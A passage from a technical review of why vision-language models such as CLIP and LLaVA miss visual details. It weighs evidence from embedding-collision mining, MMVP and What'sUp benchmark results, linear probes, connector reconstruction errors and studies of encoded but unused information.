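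Showing both images together encourages this kind of change, although it doesn't force the answers to differ. A blind model that always gave different answers would score 50%. Without this step, Gemini's pair accuracy was 27.84%, slightly below its starting accuracy, so the reference images alone didn't help. These results can't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would perform.

### Adding a second encoder

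The most direct way to test whether collisions cause errors is to give a model image features that separate the colliding pairs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* did this by training versions of LLaVA whose visual input was a weighted sum of CLIP's and DINOv2's features. All versions had the same training. The instruction score comes from LLaVA's benchmark, which measures how well a model responds to requests about an image.

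| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP pair accuracy | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0% | 76.4 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

With a 75% share of DINOv2 features, pair accuracy more than tripled, while the instruction score fell by 6 points. Above that share, both scores fell. CLIP learned from captions, so a language model can probably use its features more easily than those of an encoder trained without text.

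The researchers then kept the two sets of features separate, passing each encoder's patch vectors through its own trained connection and feeding them to the language model alternately, in their original spatial order. LLaVA's pair accuracy rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and its instruction score rose slightly, to 82.8. This version receives twice as many visual tokens, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because a higher image resolution also more than doubled the tokens and raised pair accuracy only to 6.0%.

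For LLaVA-1.5, the same method raised pair accuracy from 24.7% (37 pairs) to 31.3% (47 pairs) at equal resolution. The instruction score fell from 84.7 to 81.8, and the score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, fell from 61.3 to 58.7.

These gains fit the idea that CLIP's collisions cause some of the errors. DINOv2 helped choose the pairs, which could give it an advantage on them, but MAE, a vision-only encoder that played no part in the mining, gave almost the same result in LLaVA-1.5. At the lower resolution, pair accuracy was 27.3% with MAE and 28.0% with DINOv2, a difference of one pair.

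It is less clear that the models learned to detect the differences. All the scores for the original LLaVA, with or without DINOv2, are below the 25% that a blind model can reach, so the rise from 5.5% to 18.7% could mean only that its answers became less one-sided. Individual accuracy would help settle this, but the published results for these versions include only pair accuracy. LLaVA-1.5 scored above 25%, at 31.3%, but with 150 pairs a blind model could occasionally score that high by luck.

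The result for the version with only DINOv2 is the hardest to explain by collisions alone. None of the MMVP pairs collide in DINOv2, yet the model failed on 87% of them. Either DINOv2's features lacked the details needed to answer the questions, or the language model couldn't use them.

The change from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 raises a similar problem. Both models used CLIP as their only encoder and had the same resolution, but pair accuracy rose from 6.0% to 24.7%, a larger gain than DINOv2 gave in any of these experiments. LLaVA-1.5 had a newer language model and a larger, more varied set of training questions. The score on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, also rose, from 50.1 to 85.9. Guessing gives a score of 50, so the original LLaVA was no better than guessing even on simple questions about pictures that nobody had mined for collisions.

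## Does high similarity mean that the encoder has lost the difference?

A high cosine similarity doesn't show that an encoder has lost the difference between two inputs. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answers almost every left/right question about pairs of photographs whose average CLIP similarity is 0.995, above MMVP's threshold of 0.95. However, LLaVA-1.5 works from patch tokens, while collision mining compares pooled embeddings. The pooled embedding also keeps the difference for some kinds of pictures, but not for others.

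### How much room a high cosine leaves

Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c are √(2 − 2c) apart. At MMVP's threshold of 0.95, that distance can be up to 0.32, and at a cosine of 0.995 it is still 0.10. The second cosine is ten times closer to 1, but the distance is only about three times smaller.

These distances are large compared with the differences in score that determine which caption CLIP ranks higher. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, used CLIP to compare 22,000 images with their real captions and with altered versions that had, for example, a wrong colour or number. The median similarity was 0.303 for the real captions and 0.294 for the altered ones, a gap of 0.009. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration came after CLIP's 77-token limit, so the score couldn't change. Among the other pairs, the score dropped by 0.008 or more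 in fewer than half.

The distance between two images limits how differently CLIP can score them. Let z₁ and z₂ be the embeddings of the images, and t₁ and t₂ those of two captions. CLIP's preference for the first caption is z₁·(t₁ − t₂) for the first image and z₂·(t₁ − t₂) for the second. These preferences differ by

(z₁ − z₂)·(t₁ − t₂) = ‖z₁ − z₂‖ × ‖t₁ − t₂‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two difference vectors. If the images have a cosine of 0.995 and the captions a cosine of 0.95, the two distances multiply to 0.032, more than three times the typical gap of 0.009. So there is enough room for CLIP to choose correctly, but only if the images differ in roughly the same direction as the captions. If θ is close to 90 degrees, the preferences are almost equal however far apart the images are. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, found that swapping the two objects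 in a caption does change its embedding, yet CLIP's choices between the two versions stay close to chance.

Adding a false detail to a correct description can even raise its CLIP score, so the scores are a poor guide to what CLIP's embeddings contain. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) compared short, correct descriptions of COCO photographs with the same descriptions plus one false detail. In 509 comparisons, CLIP scored the correct description higher only 34.0% of the time, and 27.8% when the false detail was a relation between objects.

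Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, use a small example to show that vectors with high cosine similarity can still be easy to tell apart. The vectors [10, 11, 12] and [12, 11, 10] have a cosine similarity of 361/365, or 0.989, but their entries are in opposite order. Subtracting the first entry from the last gives 2 for the first vector and −2 for the second, so a simple readout can separate them.

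The example is easier than real images because nothing else varies. Two photographs of a mug and a plate also differ in lighting, background and the exact position of each object. A useful readout has to find a difference that stays consistent across many such scenes. The arithmetic shows only that this is possible at a cosine of 0.995.

### One encoder, two very different scores

Li and colleagues tested this on What'sUp, a benchmark that Kamath, Hessel and Chang built from their own photographs of household objects. One part of the benchmark consists of pairs of photographs of the same two objects, with the first object to the left of the second in one photograph and to the right in the other. CLIP's embeddings of the two photographs have an average cosine similarity of 0.995. For each photograph, CLIP had to choose between the "left" and "right" captions.

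CLIP's pair accuracy was 1.9% (two of 103 pairs), and its individual accuracy was 49.0%. These figures imply that it chose the same caption for both photographs in 97 pairs. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image encoder with its weights frozen, got 98.1% of the pairs right.

The revised version of the paper gives LLaVA-1.5's main result as 93.2% because it scores the model differently. In the first version, LLaVA-1.5 wrote an answer to a question such as "Is the mug to the left of or to the right of the plate?" In the revised version, it was asked whether the figure showed each caption, and the caption with the higher probability of a "yes" was taken as its choice. This is closer to CLIP's task, since both models score captions. The revised paper keeps the results for written answers in its appendix.

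The table gives pair accuracies under both methods. LLaMA-3-V is another multimodal language model built on the same frozen encoder, and sets A and B are the two halves of What'sUp.

| Relation | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5, caption scores | LLaVA-1.5, written answers | LLaMA-3-V, caption scores | LLaMA-3-V, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (set A) | 1.9% | 93.2% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 80.6% |
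| On or under (set A) | 23.3% | 52.4% | 60.2% | 64.1% | 20.4% |
| Left or right (set B) | 10.8% | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 46.1% |
| In front or behind (set B) | 7.8% | 52.9% | 97.1% | 47.1% | 41.2% |

The scoring method greatly affects the results. Using the same encoder and photographs, LLaMA-3-V had a pair accuracy on "on or under" of 64.1% with one method and 20.4% with the other. For the written answers, Li and colleagues also chose the wording that worked best for each model. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can obtain the information at all, but a user asking an arbitrary question may get worse results.

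Even so, LLaVA-1.5's left/right scores are far above the 25% expected of a blind model. A collision between pooled embeddings therefore doesn't force a system with the same encoder to fail. The first premise of the argument for mining doesn't hold here, because LLaVA-1.5 receives patch tokens, and a cosine of 0.995 between the pooled embeddings is only weak evidence about those.

### Why LLaVA succeeds where CLIP fails

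LLaVA-1.5 differs from CLIP in its training data, language model and use of patch tokens, among other things. Li and colleagues changed these one at a time. The table gives the main results on the left/right pairs of set A.

| Model | Individual accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with all patch tokens | 84.5% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with only the pooled token | 44.2% | 8.7% |
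| CLIP | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on LLaVA-1.5's data | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| The same, with "left" and "right" swapped in extra negative captions | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| CLIP with patch tokens | 47.6% | 9.7% |
| CLIP with patch tokens and their positions | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a stronger text encoder | 50.5% | 10.7% |

The pooled token is the vector that CLIP converts into its pooled embedding. To test its importance, Li and colleagues trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5. The version with all patch tokens scored 68.9%, and the version with only the pooled token scored 8.7%. Their training method used less compute than the original's, which may be why even the first score was so low. The pooled-token version's individual accuracy was below 50%, so there is no sign that it could tell left from right.

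LLaVA-1.5's success shows that the encoder as a whole keeps the difference between left and right, but the version restricted to the pooled token failed almost as badly as CLIP. Mining therefore correctly predicted failure for a system that receives only a pooled embedding.

Training data alone didn't explain why LLaVA-1.5 did better than CLIP. LLaVA-1.5's training set contains about 14,000 answers and captions with phrases such as "on the left", which was enough for it to learn the relation. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the same data with its image encoder frozen, its pair accuracy didn't improve. Two similar models, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, also stayed at 5% or below. Unfreezing SigLIP's image encoder raised its score to at most 3.9%.

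These experiments used one dataset and fairly short training, with batches of 512 where the original CLIP used 32,768. CLIP might still learn to tell left from right with a much larger set of suitable data. But the experiments show that the examples that worked for LLaVA-1.5 don't work with CLIP's method of matching one image vector to one text vector.

Patch tokens alone weren't enough either. Li and colleagues trained small networks on top of the frozen CLIP to combine the patch tokens into a new image vector. Pair accuracy rose to 9.7%, and to 22.3% when the networks also received each patch's position, still below the 25% expected from random guessing. Individual accuracy was only 54.9%. A stronger text encoder, made from a version of Llama 3, lowered the pair accuracy again.

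The last experiment tested whether a model has to generate text to succeed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to produce a single vector for an image or a text, so that they could compare the two by cosine similarity, as in CLIP. This version outperformed CLIP on What'sUp, but only if the prompt for the image included the question. The same happened on the pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*. With the question, pair accuracy was 30.0% on MMVP and 37.8% on MMVP-VLM. Without it, accuracy fell to 9.3% and 11.9%, below CLIP's 14.0% and 20.7%.

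A single vector can therefore represent the detail if the model's input specifies which detail to represent. CLIP has to produce one embedding that serves every possible caption, so the direction a dog is facing has to share that embedding with everything else in the picture. The modified LLaVA-1.5 also receives a question, which specifies what to emphasise. Two photographs could then collide in their general embeddings and still get clearly different vectors when the question is about direction.

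### When the pooled embedding keeps the difference

LLaVA-1.5 fails when it is given only the pooled token, which suggests that the pooled embedding has lost the difference between left and right. But a network can also fail because it has not learned to use information that is present. A more direct test is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an embedding's entries, with weights learned from labelled examples. If the probe predicts the correct relation for new objects, the embedding must contain information about that relation.

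Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, trained such probes on ten encoders' pooled embeddings of What'sUp photographs. The encoders included several versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2. The probes distinguished left from right with 65% to 94% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Subtracting the embedding of each photograph's mirror image raised accuracy to between 77% and 99%. The subtraction removes everything that mirroring doesn't change, such as which objects are present. So for these photographs, even the pooled embedding retains the left-right relation, despite the very high cosine similarity.

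Pooled embeddings don't always preserve the difference. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also made artificial images by pasting two objects onto a plain background and rotating their positions by 90 degrees at a time. Probes on the pooled embeddings could almost always tell whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine of the ten encoders they were close to chance on which object was on which side. Probes on the patch tokens of the same images distinguished all four arrangements with 81% to 99% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%.

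Probes on the pooled embeddings gave a similar result on ordinary photographs, scoring between 48% and 53% on left/right questions about cluttered COCO scenes. The difference in performance between COCO and What'sUp matters for mining because pictures from ImageNet and web collections look more like COCO scenes than like two objects on a table. The pooled embedding may therefore have lost the difference between two mined images, even though it keeps the difference between the images in What'sUp pairs.

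### Why LLaVA-1.5 still does badly on MMVP

If LLaVA-1.5 can use details that CLIP's scores miss, its low score on MMVP needs another explanation. Li and colleagues measured its pair accuracy at 25.3%, close to both chance and the 24.7% reported in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They argue that the relevant information often reaches the model but has too little influence on its answers.

The individual scores support this. LLaVA-1.5 answered 185 of the 300 questions correctly (61.7%) and got both answers right in 38 pairs. If every answer matched one of the two options, it gave the same answer to both images in 109 pairs and different answers in 41. It was right about both images in 38 of those 41 pairs, whereas a blind model would be right in about half. LLaVA-1.5 could thus clearly tell some of the images apart, but in most pairs the difference between the images wasn't enough to change its answer.

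Li and colleagues tried to strengthen the influence of the image without retraining the model. They used a decoding method called M3ID, which computes the probability of each next word twice, once with the image and once without it. The second calculation shows what the language model would expect from the question alone. Unless the model is already confident, M3ID then favours words that the image made more likely:

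adjusted score = with image + w × (with image − without image)

Here "with image" and "without image" are the logarithms of the two probabilities, and the weight w grows as the answer gets longer. Pair accuracy rose to 31.3%, the same as for a larger LLaVA-1.5 with DINOv2's features added. Individual accuracy rose to 64.3%. The model gave different answers in about ten more pairs, and nearly all of these were correct. This small gain came without any new visual information.

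Li and colleagues also relaxed the scoring. Under the usual rule, a model that gives "open" a probability of 90% for a picture of open wings and 60% for a picture of closed wings fails the pair, because it picks "open" both times. Under the relaxed rule it passes, because the probability of "open" is higher for the picture of open wings. Guessing scores 50% under this rule.

| Model | Usual pair accuracy | Relaxed score |
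|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.3% | 73.3% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% |

With 150 pairs, both relaxed scores are too high to be due to chance. Even CLIP's scores therefore reflect some of the differences in MMVP, although the search selected these pairs for their similarity in CLIP. But if a model can tell the images apart in some pairs and guesses in the rest, LLaVA-1.5's score of 73.3% would mean that it can tell them apart in only about 47% of pairs, and CLIP's 64.0% would mean 28%. In the remaining pairs, the detail may be missing from the encoder, or LLaVA-1.5 may not have learned to use it.

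Scores from another model make the second possibility more likely for at least some pairs. In the revised version of the paper, the models had to match each of two captions to the correct image in an MMVP pair. LLaVA-1.5 matched both captions correctly in 36.0% of pairs, and LLaMA-3-V, which uses the same frozen encoder, did so in 50.0%.

Relaxed scoring doesn't help CLIP on every benchmark. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used a comparable test on the left/right photographs of What'sUp. The two photographs of a pair compete for one caption, so a general preference for the word "left" can't affect the result. The ten encoders averaged 50.2% accuracy, no better than guessing. CLIP's scores fail on those photographs because they don't respond to the relation at all, whereas part of the failure on MMVP comes from a preference for one of the captions.

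### Does similarity between two images mean anything in CLIP?

Another objection is that CLIP's image-to-image similarities are unreliable, because its training compares images with texts and never with other images. Several researchers have reached this conclusion, known as the intra-modal misalignment hypothesis. They point out, for instance, that a photograph of a cat can be closer to one of a dog than to another photograph of a cat. If such similarities were accidents of training, some image collisions could be too.

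The theoretical argument is that an image's similarity to a caption doesn't fix the image's position. Two photographs can be equally similar to "a photo of a cat" whether they are close together or far apart. Herzog and Wang, in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that training uses many captions, and that each one narrows the possible positions. On a circle, a point's similarity to one caption leaves two possible positions, and its similarity to a second caption usually decides between them. In the same way, 768 suitably different captions fix an embedding of 768 numbers. The similarities between images then follow from their similarities to the captions.

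This reply is geometrically correct, but it depends on the image-to-caption similarities being accurate. If CLIP gives images of a left-facing and a right-facing dog the same score for every caption, their embeddings will coincide, reproducing the error in the scores.

Herzog and Wang compared CLIP with encoders that, unlike CLIP, are trained by comparing images with each other. On an easy collection of dog and cat photographs, they used each photograph to search for others of the same animal. CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100, DINOv2 81.8 and the newer DINOv3 84.3. When CLIP searched with text instead, it scored 99.3. The weaker results with images can't be due to CLIP's training, since the DINO models had the same problem. A more likely cause is that a photograph doesn't specify what the search is for. A cat on a sofa resembles a dog on a sofa in many ways, and a general-purpose encoder should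 represent those similarities too.

They also compared SigLIP, which learned only from image-text pairs, with SigLIP 2, which was also trained with an objective for images alone. The two encoders had almost the same distribution of similarities between images. When the encoders classified images from 16 examples per class, without text, SigLIP averaged 82.5% over 11 datasets, SigLIP 2 83.0%, DINOv2 78.2% and CLIP 73.5%. These encoders learned from different data, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. But SigLIP's result shows that training on image-text pairs can produce useful similarities between images.

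In another experiment, which is more relevant to collisions, Herzog and Wang kept only the directions of the embedding space in which the names of object classes vary most. With CLIP, this raised the average score for finding images of the same class from 53.7 to 61.3, but lowered the scores for finding driving scenes with the same weather or time of day by 2.3 and 1.0 points, respectively. The ordinary cosine combines all these properties into one number, so two images can have a high cosine because they match in nearly every property, including many that don't matter for the question.

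Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly disprove the hypothesis. The tasks they studied mostly depend on an image's main subject, while the two images in a collision often share that subject and differ in a detail. An encoder could be reliable on those tasks and still be poor at distinguishing the two images.

However, the objection is weak for very similar images. If two image embeddings are 0.10 apart, their similarities to any given caption can differ by at most 0.10. A very high cosine between two images therefore limits how differently CLIP can score them against captions, which is the comparison it was trained to make. Lower cosines are harder to interpret because the images may differ in directions that few captions describe.

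### What a collision may still indicate

A collision in the pooled embeddings may be a sign that a difference is hard to extract, even where the encoder keeps it. Some of Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's results fit this idea. They used a simple calculation on the patch tokens to estimate which object is further left. It was right 89% to 99% of the time on What'sUp, where the pooled embeddings also contain the relation, but only 72% to 75% on the cluttered COCO scenes, where probes on the pooled embeddings were at chance. However, the two tests weren't identical, and clutter could independently make both the patch-token calculation and the probes less accurate.

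Text encoders also lose some kinds of information more than others. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* found that CLIP's pooled text embedding loses information about spatial relations but keeps 98% of the measured information about colour. Two larger versions of CLIP have the same problem with spatial relations. A list of mined collisions may therefore show which kinds of detail CLIP summarises poorly, and a downstream system has to get those details from somewhere other than the pooled embedding.

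Cosine similarity is a poor measure of how difficult a pair will be for a model built on the encoder. The left/right pairs in What'sUp have an average similarity of 0.995, and LLaVA-1.5 gets almost all of them right. MMVP's similarity threshold is only 0.95, yet LLaVA-1.5 fails on three quarters of its pairs. CLIP's own accuracy isn't a reliable guide either. Of the four What'sUp tests, CLIP does best on the "on or under" test, where LLaVA-1.5 does worst under both scoring methods.

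Li and colleagues conclude that whether an encoder has lost information should depend on the kind of model that uses it, and possibly on the task. This suggests a second check when mining finds a collision between pooled embeddings. Before predicting an error, one could use other examples of the same distinction to train a simple readout on the patch tokens or word vectors that the downstream system receives. If the readout fails, the encoder is more likely to have lost the difference, but if it succeeds, any error must come from a later stage.

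## If the encoder keeps the difference, why does the system miss it?

A detail the encoder keeps can still have no effect on the answer. The scoring rule that compares images with captions may not respond to it, the connector between the encoder and the language model may distort it, or the language model may receive it but not use it. The evidence is weaker for the connector than for the other two.

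### Scores that can't tell left from right

A readout is a rule that turns an encoder's features into a score. In *Readout Blindness*, Li and colleagues prove that some readouts can't distinguish "a mug left of a plate" from "a plate left of a mug", no matter how the encoder is trained.

The simplest example is a score that encodes each word separately and adds up how well the words match parts of the image. The two captions contain the same words, so they get the same total. Adding information about how the objects relate doesn't help if that information is symmetric. For instance, the distance from the mug to the plate equals the distance from the plate to the mug, so it can't show which one is on the left. A score built only from word matches and symmetric relations gives both captions the same value for every image, no matter how good the features are. If a tie counts as half right, accuracy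 on such pairs is exactly 50%.

This theorem doesn't cover CLIP's own score, because CLIP encodes each caption as a whole and can therefore score the two captions differently. Only an experiment can show whether the correct caption scores higher.

A readout that recovers direction has to compare the objects' positions and keep the sign of the difference. Li and colleagues match each noun to the patches that resemble it and compute the noun's average position c, weighted by the strength of each match. The score is

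D = e · (c_subject − c_object)

where e is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction the caption names. Suppose that horizontal positions run from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, with the mug at 0.3 and the plate at 0.7. For "left of", e points left, so the caption with the mug on the left scores 0.4 and the swapped caption scores −0.4. The method requires no training and leaves the encoder unchanged.

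The table compares CLIP's usual score with this position score. VG-Relation, COCO-spatial and VSR consist of ordinary photographs.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP, usual score | CLIP, position score | SigLIP 2, position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG-Relation, left/right | 50% | 49.6% | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| COCO-spatial | 50% | 45.3% | 92.3% | 96.5% |
| VSR, horizontal relations | 50% | 53.9% | 73.9% | 76.1% |
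| What'sUp, set B | 50% | 53.7% | 93.2% | 100% |
| What'sUp, set A | 25% | 27.0% | 31.6% | 74.3% |

When Li and colleagues replaced each VG-Relation photograph with an unrelated one, the position score's accuracy with CLIP fell to 49.0%, so its success depends on the images. The method does badly with CLIP on set A, apparently because it often misplaces the objects. On the full set of 412 photographs, the estimated positions contradicted the true relation 147 times with CLIP and 36 times with SigLIP 2. Some of the errors on VSR occur instead because the method always judges left and right from the viewer's side, while some captions use the perspective of an object in the picture.

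The results don't quite show that CLIP's features encode direction, because the positions come from the grid of patches and CLIP only has to identify which patches show the mug. But a multimodal language model that receives the patch tokens in a fixed order has both kinds of information, so it could in principle make the same comparison.

### What this means for mining by similarity

If similar embeddings explained CLIP's errors, the errors should be concentrated among the most similar captions. Li and colleagues tested this on the 3,918 left/right items from VG-Relation, each with a correct caption and one with the nouns swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 49.64% of the time, although the two captions in each pair always had different embeddings.

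The median distance between the two captions was 0.2251. It was 0.2264 among the 1,785 items that CLIP got wrong and the position score got right, and 0.2276 among the items that both got right. The captions were therefore about as far apart when CLIP alone was wrong as when both were right.

For embeddings of length 1, a distance of 0.2251 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.975. A typical pair is therefore well above MultiMon's cutoff of 0.88 and counts as a collision, and CLIP does fail at this kind of distinction. Mining by similarity could have identified swapped positions as a weakness, but it wouldn't have shown which items CLIP would get wrong.

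CLIP seems to have been guessing, which makes that second result less damaging than it looks. The position score was right on about 90% of the items CLIP got wrong and about 90% of the items it got right, so there is no sign that CLIP succeeded on the easier items. If its correct answers were mostly luck, no property of the captions could have predicted them. Similarity might still help predict errors on distinctions that CLIP handles better than chance.

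### Images and captions that encode the same fact differently

CLIP's score also fails to track which property belongs to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested this on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. Given a scene with, for example, a red cube and a blue sphere, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. It was right 58% of the time, and 50% of the time on a similar test with pictures of animals, the same as guessing.

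The researchers then examined the image and text embeddings separately. For each type of object, they trained a linear probe to identify its colour, and tested it on combinations of colour and object that weren't in its training data. On CLEVR, the probes were 96% accurate on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings. Guessing among the eight possible colours would be right about 12% of the time.

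An embedding that only lists the colours in a scene already narrows the choice, so the probes need a stricter baseline than guessing. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained encoders to record which colours were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these embeddings scored 66% for images and 85% for texts. CLIP's embeddings do contain the links, but they beat this baseline by less than they beat guessing. The links are also harder to read in crowded scenes. Accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many.

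Matching fails because the image and text encoders represent the links differently. On CLEVR, the image and text probe weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.20. The difference between two caption embeddings therefore points in a different direction from the difference between the corresponding image embeddings, so it barely changes the cosine score.

Koishigarina and colleagues corrected much of this with a single matrix A, which they applied to the text embedding before comparing it with the image embedding:

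score = image embedding · (A × text embedding)

They trained only the matrix, using swapped captions as negatives. Accuracy on CLEVR rose from 58% to 95%, and the similarity between the two sets of probe weights rose from 0.20 to 0.75. A matrix trained on COCO photographs raised accuracy on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests from 63% to 82% for relations, but only from 63% to 69% for attributes. The matrix also slightly lowered CLIP's accuracy at classifying pictures of single objects.

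A downstream system that learns its own mapping from the embeddings could make a similar correction. Poor matching by CLIP is therefore weak evidence that such a system will fail to link colours to objects in simple scenes. This doesn't extend to every detail, since probes on pooled embeddings performed at chance when distinguishing left from right in cluttered photographs.

### What the connector discards

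In a multimodal language model, the encoder's patch vectors pass through a connector, a network that converts them into input for the language model. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how this step changes the vectors in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's connector keeps all 576 vectors per image, Qwen2.5-VL's merges them into 144, and Idefics2's compresses them into 64.

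The researchers also measured how many of an image's nearest neighbours stay the same after the connector. The overlap was at most 61.6% for LLaVA and about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. But a change of neighbours isn't necessarily a loss. When the researchers used each bird photograph to search for others of the same species, the share of searches with a correct result in the top five fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA. For Qwen2.5-VL, whose connector changed the neighbours most, it rose from 11.7% to 26.4%.

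For their other, more direct measure, they trained a second network to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the connector's output and treated the reconstruction error as a sign of lost information. They compared these errors with answers to questions about photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, in which annotators had marked the region containing each answer.

LLaVA was less accurate when the patches in the marked region had large reconstruction errors, whereas larger errors in the rest of the image were associated with slightly better accuracy. In one example, LLaVA was asked "What is the fifth number?" and answered 18 instead of 8. Several patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the largest errors. Idefics2 gave worse answers when errors were larger anywhere in the image. For Qwen2.5-VL, there was no clear relationship.

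This supports connector loss as one cause of wrong answers, but there are two reasons for doubt. Small or blurred text may be both hard to reconstruct and hard to read, without either problem causing the other. The reconstruction network may also fail to recover information that is still there, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested two networks on the same LLaVA connector and photographs, the average error was 0.050 with a simple network and 0.237 with a larger transformer. Most of the larger error must come from the transformer, since the connector was the same. The study used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL and the simple network for LLaVA, so the errors of the three models aren't comparable.

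### Separating encoder limits from extraction limits

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, distinguish two reasons a model might misread a chart. The encoder may not have captured the information, or the language model may not have learned to extract it. They separated these causes by training one part at a time.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on 250,000 chart examples with its original CLIP encoder frozen, so any improvement had to come from better extraction of the information already in the encoder's output. They also trained CLIP on about eight million captions, mostly about charts, with false captions as negatives. They then repeated the LLaVA training with this new encoder, again frozen. The table gives accuracy on four sets of chart questions. To test CLIP on its own, they had it pick the true caption from a few options.

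| Test | CLIP alone | LLaVA-1.5 before chart training | After chart training | After chart training, with retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigureQA | 48.6% | 51.2% | 78.4% | 86.2% |
| DVQA, hard version | 27.2% | 25.3% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| PlotQA | 22.1% | 12.6% | 41.7% | 44.8% |
| ChartQA | 18.8% | 18.3% | 53.0% | 54.9% |

On FigureQA's yes/no questions, CLIP did no better than guessing, yet LLaVA reached 78.4% with the same frozen encoder and gained another 7.8 points with the retrained one. Extracting the information was therefore a larger problem than encoding it. When Liu and colleagues used a CLIP encoder with random weights instead, LLaVA's chart training failed, so the original encoder must have supplied useful information.

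The better encoder helped partly by making LLaVA learn faster. With 50,000 to 100,000 training examples from one chart collection at a time, the retrained encoder had an advantage of more than 4 to 6 points, depending on the test. With 800,000 examples, the advantage was about 1 point on PlotQA and the easy version of DVQA, and 4 points on the hard version. Some of the information that seemed to be missing was apparently present, but in a form that took more examples to learn.

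LLaVA was still more accurate on questions where the retrained CLIP picked the right caption than on those where it picked a wrong one, so CLIP's performance had some value for predicting LLaVA's errors. Some charts may be easier for both models, but an evaluator could use the pattern to predict errors even if that explains it. With more training, LLaVA also improved steadily on the questions that CLIP got wrong, so these predictions become less reliable as the language model learns the task.

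### Evidence that reaches the language model

Even if the connector loses no information, a language model may not use what it receives. On the left/right items from VG-Relation, the position score from the size of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses was 40.6 percentage points more accurate with the correct photographs than with unrelated ones. For LLaVA-1.5's written answers, the difference was only 15.6 points. So on ordinary photographs, LLaVA-1.5 gets much less information about direction than a simple calculation on similar features does, despite its high scores on the left/right pairs of What'sUp.

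In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens with colours, materials and shapes. At each layer of the language model, after the connector, they converted each of the image's vectors into a ranking of words, using the part of the model that normally selects the next word. If "red" ranked above other colours in the patches showing a traffic light, they took this as evidence that the model had encoded the light as red. Trained probes combined the evidence across layers and also checked for the object itself.

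By this measure, the correct answer was available in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Allowing for mistakes by the probes, the shares were at least 77.5% and 61.0%. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the relevant object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests the probes detected something the model could use, although most errors remained.

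These shares are high partly because the probes had an easier task than the model. The researchers gave them the object's location and a list of possible answers, while the model had to find the object itself. The photographs also weren't mined for collisions, and the questions didn't cover direction or counting, so the shares may be quite different on MMVP.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested six models on data that included MMVP. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how much the model's output changed. For 83 images, the blur barely changed the output of one model, Qwen3-VL. On these images, probes on the six models' encoders could detect the blur with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the images.

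This is weaker evidence of unused information, because detecting blur isn't the same as knowing the answer, and a dog may still be recognisable in a blurred image. On MMVP, insensitivity to blur didn't predict errors either. Qwen3-VL got 15% of questions wrong in the fifth of the sample where blurring mattered least, and 25% in the fifth where it mattered most.

Two other studies suggest where in the language model the information might fail to affect the answer. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) could read the evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information useful for outlining objects builds up over the first two thirds of the layers and then drops steeply. If other details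 do the same, some may have faded by the layers that determine the answer.

A language model can also make up for weak image features. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) reduced the context in the image vectors of three CLIP-based models and found that the language model could largely recover the lost performance. The same encoder weakness may therefore cause failures in one system but not in another.

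### Removing concepts on MMVP images

In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of individual errors by LLaVA-Next, a later version of LLaVA. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into many features, most inactive for any given input. People can often interpret a feature from the images that activate it most. Setting a feature to zero shows whether the model's answer depends on it.

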